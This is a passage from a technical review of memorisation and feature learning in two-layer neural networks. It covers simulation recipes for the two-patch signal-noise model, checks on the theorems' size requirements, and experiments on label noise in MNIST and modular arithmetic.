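| Dimension d | 100 to 1,100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Neurons per class m | 10 | 20 | Not listed |
| Signal length | 1 to 11 | 2 | 20 |
| Noise σ_p | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Permanently flipped labels | 10% | None | 10% |
| Step size η | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
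| Steps | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |

Kou and colleagues use PyTorch's default starting weights, which are uniform between −1/√d and 1/√d for a neuron with d inputs. With σ_p = 1, the typical starting response to noise is therefore 0.58 at any dimension. The size of this response matters little for the ReLU, whose growth rate doesn't depend on it, but it is too large for q = 2 or q = 3, where a clean separation between signal and noise needs a small starting response. The other two papers don't list the starting weights with these settings. A standard deviation σ₀ of 0.001 for the starting weights is below the upper limits in all three papers' theorems, if we set the unknown constants to 1.

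### A recipe

1. Choose n, d, m, σ_p and an SNR, and set μ = (SNR·σ_p√d, 0, …, 0).
2. Draw n labels and n Gaussian noise vectors. Set the first entry of each noise vector to zero, which makes it orthogonal to μ.
3. Draw the starting weights with standard deviation σ₀ and keep a copy.
4. Apply the gradient step to all n examples at once. Choose η so that ησ_p²d/(nm) and η‖μ‖²/m are both about 0.1 or less. In Huang and colleagues' run they are 0.06 and 0.1.
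5. Every few steps, record the largest γ, the largest ρᵢ for each example, the training loss and error, and the test error on 2,000 fresh examples.
6. Stop when the training loss falls below 0.01.

When the noise is orthogonal to the signal μ, a neuron's γ is the change in aᵣ⟨wᵣ, μ⟩ since initialisation. The noise coefficients ρᵣ,ᵢ take slightly more work because the noise vectors are not orthogonal to each other. One can add up the increments from the update rule, or solve the n equations ⟨wᵣ − wᵣ(0), ξₖ⟩ = Σᵢ ρᵣ,ᵢ⟨ξᵢ, ξₖ⟩/‖ξᵢ‖² for each neuron. If some labels are flipped, it helps to plot the coefficients of correctly labelled and flipped examples separately, as Han and colleagues do. A single maximum over all examples would hide the second stage, in which the network memorises mainly the flipped ones.

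Stopping at a chosen training loss is safer than stopping after a fixed number of steps. Kou and colleagues report a training loss below 0.01 after 100 steps for every setting in the table. But if the network averages its neurons' outputs, as in the formula in their paper, the update rule gives a loss of about 0.3 after 100 steps at d = 100 and a signal length of 1. Reaching 0.01 would take about 4,000 steps. A network that sums its neurons' outputs would reach 0.01 in 100 steps, so the code probably sums them.

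Two control runs catch most programming errors. Without a signal (μ = 0), the network should reach zero training error and a test error of 50%. Without noise, it should reach zero test error.

### Drawing the boundary

To draw the boundary, one can repeat the simulation over a grid of SNRs and training set sizes, with d and σ_p fixed, and mark where the test error crosses 25%. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, 20% is a reasonable cut-off, and Kou and colleagues use it for their heat map. With 2,000 test examples, the sampling error is about one percentage point. The random starting weights probably matter more near the boundary, so each cell needs several runs.

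Theory predicts the slope of the boundary better than its position, because the unknown constants affect only the position. On a log-log plot of SNR against n, the boundary should be a straight line with slope −1/3 for q = 3, −1/2 for q = 2 and −1/4 for the ReLU. Huang and colleagues varied n from 100 to 700 for the squared ReLU, with 1,000 steps at η = 1. Over that range, the SNR at the boundary should fall by a factor of 2.6 for the squared ReLU, 1.9 for q = 3 and 1.6 for the ReLU. The last two would be hard to distinguish on a coarse grid.

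For the squared ReLU, the growth rates imply a boundary at an SNR of √(2/n), which is 0.14 for 100 examples and 0.053 for 700. Huang and colleagues tested SNRs from 0.03 to 0.10, so plain gradient descent should fail at all of them for n = 100 and succeed at the higher ones for n = 700. Their heat map agrees with the scaling, but extending the grid to higher SNRs would help in measuring the slope.

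### Signs of a faulty run

**The weights hardly move.** If each neuron moves much less than its starting length, the network is close to the lazy regime, and the run doesn't test a theory of feature learning. PyTorch's default gives a neuron a starting length of 0.58. In Kou and colleagues' setting with d = 1,100, again assuming that the code adds the neurons' outputs, the neurons would move by only about a fifth of that length. With σ₀ = 0.001, the same movement would be about three times the starting length. Another check is to divide σ₀ by 10 and see whether the same component still dominates.

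**The boundary is blurred.** For q = 2 or q = 3, a smaller σ₀ should sharpen it, but training will take more steps. If it stays blurred, inspecting individual runs can show whether some learn the signal while others memorise, or whether every run memorises part of the data and learns the signal from the rest. For the ReLU, a gradual transition is normal. When the SNR doubles, taking n·d·SNR⁴ from 0.25 to 4, the single-neuron estimate of test error falls from 31% to 2%.

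**The noise vectors overlap too much.** The usual proofs need the sum of each noise vector's absolute inner products with all the others to be well below its own squared length. The ratio of that sum to the squared length is about 3.6 in Huang and colleagues' setting and 1.8 in Han and colleagues'. In Kou and colleagues' it falls from 1.5 at d = 100 to 0.5 at d = 1,100. These simulations still work because most of the overlaps cancel. When they don't cancel, a neuron's response to ξᵢ drifts away from ρᵢ, and the neuron may switch off on an example it had begun to memorise. Logging both the response and ρᵢ makes this visible.

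### The sizes that the theorems require

For q = 3, Cao and colleagues require d to be of order m⁴n⁴, which is 10¹² for m = 10 neurons per class and n = 100 examples. Storing the noise vectors for that training set would take 400 terabytes. The dimension must be this large because the starting weights can be neither too small nor too large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a typical starting response to noise must lie between n/√d and 1/(m²n). Both limits are 0.0001 at d = 10¹², and at any smaller d the lower limit exceeds the upper one, so no starting size meets both.

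The ReLU theorem requires an input dimension of only about n², or 10⁴ for 100 examples, but its logarithmic factors are large. With m = 10, a failure probability of 1% and a million steps, they multiply to about 2,200, which raises the required dimension to 22 million, ignoring constant factors. A 12-megapixel colour photograph has 36 million numbers, so a set of 100 such photographs would just qualify. CIFAR-10 falls far short because it has many small images.

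Huang and colleagues also require the dimension d to be at least of order n², but their limits on the starting weights are compatible only if d is at least of order n⁴. For the 200 examples in their simulation, n⁴ is 1.6 billion, but they used 2,000 dimensions. Their step size of 0.5 was also 250 times the theorem's limit, ignoring constants and logarithms. The simulation still behaved as predicted, which suggests that these conditions are needed more for the proof than for the network to behave this way.

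We can simulate the dimensions that the theorems require, because the gradient step uses the data only through inner products. For each neuron, we can store its response to μ and its n responses to the noise vectors, and update these numbers directly from the table of inner products ⟨ξᵢ, ξₖ⟩. For 100 examples the table has 10,000 entries, whatever the dimension. At d = 10¹², each diagonal entry is almost exactly σ_p²d, and the others are random numbers of size σ_p²√d. With the largest step size that Cao and colleagues allow, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise takes about 7 million steps to escape. A laptop can run this many steps, since each one takes little computation. To calculate the test error, we also need the inner products between the neurons, because they determine how the neurons respond to fresh noise.

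### The assumptions about the network and the data

Fixing the output layer may change the result more than one would expect. When both layers of a ReLU network train from a small start, a neuron's output weight grows along with its first-layer weights, so its contribution to the output grows roughly like the square of its response. Huang and colleagues chose the squared ReLU for this reason. If they are right, an ordinary ReLU network with both layers trained should follow the boundary for q = 2 rather than q = 1. For n = 100 and d = 10,000, that boundary is at an SNR of 0.1 instead of 0.032. Montanari and Urbani train both layers on data without patches, and LaBonte and Muthukumar do so with a spurious feature, but the proofs for the two-patch model keep the output layer fixed. A reader can test the conjecture by making the output weights trainable in the recipe above.

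The least realistic assumption is probably that every example contains an exact copy of a signal. Kou and colleagues let the noise overlap with μ, but each example still contains a perfect copy of μ or −μ. Meng and colleagues allow two signals per class, and so do Allen-Zhu and Li, who also vary each signal's strength between examples. The model of Frei and colleagues is closer to real data because it adds noise to the signal itself, so the signal looks different in every example. Meng and colleagues' proof also gives a useful check for simulations of the XOR data. Under its conditions, a neuron's response to the other class's signal never rises more than η‖μ‖²/m above its starting size.

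Full-batch training matters less for the threshold, which Chen and colleagues also derive for small batches, but it can affect the order of learning, as an experiment on arithmetic below suggests. All four papers on the two-patch model leave deeper networks to future work. Huang and colleagues did try label-noise gradient descent on deeper networks and on altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR, and report that it still helped.

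Han and colleagues also note that their wrong labels are purely random, whereas real annotators tend to confuse similar classes. A network can learn such errors as a pattern without memorising anything. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* reports runs where 40% of the images of each digit carried the label of the next digit. After one epoch, the network gave 21% of the relabelled images their wrong label. A rate of 19% would be expected by chance, because the network had also started to predict the next digit for correctly labelled images.

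### How much label noise a multilayer perceptron stores

The main experiment in that study trained a fully connected network on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons each and 669,706 weights in total. It trained for 200 epochs with Adam in batches of 256. The share of images given a random wrong label ranged from 20% to 100%, with ten runs at each rate.

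| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels were memorised | Wrong labels memorised at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 18 | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 20 | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 21 | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 23 | 96.2% |

The two stages that Han and colleagues describe also appear here. At epoch 5, the network assigned 83% to 96% of the wrongly labelled images to their true class and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6.

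At the 80% rate, the network stored about 46,000 wrong labels, or one for every 14 or 15 weights. The study also found that the network's predictions contain about 3 bits of information per image about the training labels beyond what the true class provides, or roughly a quarter of a bit per weight. Even so, no run with wrong labels reached 99.9% training accuracy under this protocol.

The overfitting clearly harmed test accuracy, which ended close to the share of correct labels in the training data, much as if the network copied the label of a similar training image. The two-patch model can explain this in general terms. In that model, memorised labels do little harm when d is much larger than n, because a new example hardly overlaps with the training examples. MNIST has far more training images (n = 60,000) than dimensions (d = 784), so a memorised wrong label affects many new images.

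Labels that are always wrong still carry information about the true class. When every image had a wrong label, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below chance, because the network had learned which class each image did not belong to. When labels were drawn at random from all ten classes, test accuracy was 10.1%. The network memorised 86% of the selected labels in that case, compared with 96% when every label was wrong. An experiment on pure memorisation should therefore draw labels at random from all classes, including the true one.

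Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, report 2,700 training runs on 30 datasets. Training accuracy's lead over validation accuracy kept growing when 40% of the labels were wrong and disappeared when the labels were correct. This fits the idea that networks memorise when labels are wrong. In the two-patch model, however, noise can dominate even when every label is correct, and test accuracy is then poor. That apparently doesn't happen on these datasets, which shows a limit of the model.

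### Whether neurons that generalise can be separated from neurons that memorise

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) studied a task with a known rule, adding two numbers modulo 113. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs formed the training set, and a chosen share of the training labels was wrong. The networks had two layers, both trained, with between 17 and 4,097 ReLU neurons. Each training step used the whole training set, and training ran for 200,000 epochs, mostly with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

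This task has a known perfect solution for the activation z². Each neuron's weights are cosine waves of one frequency ω in the inputs a and b and in the possible answer c. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces a wave in a + b. If the phases match, multiplying this wave by the output wave gives a term cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113). This term is largest when c is the correct answer, and adding neurons with different frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

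Liu and Lu found that ReLU networks learn nearly the same waves, with the memorised labels superimposed. They filtered the network by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network had nearly perfect test accuracy. The removed part retained most of the memorised labels and contributed little on new pairs. In a small transformer, a similar filter that kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

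To select whole neurons, Liu and Lu ranked them by the largest contribution each could make to the output, and kept the top group that gave the highest validation accuracy. In wide networks, this group didn't overlap with a group of low-ranked neurons that could reproduce the wrong labels. But keeping only the top group improved test accuracy far less than the filter did, and filtering that group gave worse results than filtering the whole network. So the rule is spread over many neurons that also memorise.

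In the two-patch ReLU model, too, every neuron ends up with a signal coefficient and several noise coefficients, so removing a neuron removes both signal and noise. Projecting each weight vector onto μ would separate them perfectly, and the frequency filter does something similar. Both methods require knowing the signal in advance, which is rarely possible for photographs or text.

The order of learning did not match the two-patch model. In the first epochs, the arithmetic networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. In the ReLU version of the model, the signal adds to the output on correctly labelled examples and subtracts from it on flipped ones, so it should never fit the flipped labels first. Liu and Lu attribute the effect to full-batch training, because the wrongly labelled examples are the smaller group and each of them can gain more from the shared gradient step.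 They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches.

They also report the effect for a three-layer network on MNIST, but chance explains those numbers. When a network that hasn't memorised anything misclassifies an image, its prediction still matches a random wrong label one ninth of the time.

| Wrong labels | Epoch | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on wrong labels | Expected by chance |
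|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

In the arithmetic task, chance is below 1%, so the evidence there is stronger.

### What carries over and what nobody has tested

Several qualitative predictions hold outside the two-patch model. Networks trained on photographs usually learn the true classes before they memorise wrong labels, and they eventually memorise nearly all of them. The arithmetic networks learned the rule and memorised wrong labels in the same neurons. Whether the memorised labels harm predictions on new data seems to depend on the dimension and the number of examples, but the MNIST result is only one case, far outside the theorems' conditions.

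None of these experiments tests the thresholds themselves, because nobody knows the signal length or SNR of a real dataset. The exponents are easier to test. Huang and colleagues already added noise of varying strength to CIFAR-10 images, and one could also vary the number of training images. If the added noise dominates, the n·SNR² threshold predicts that 16 times as many images let a network tolerate four times as much noise, while the ReLU threshold with a fixed output layer predicts only twice as much.
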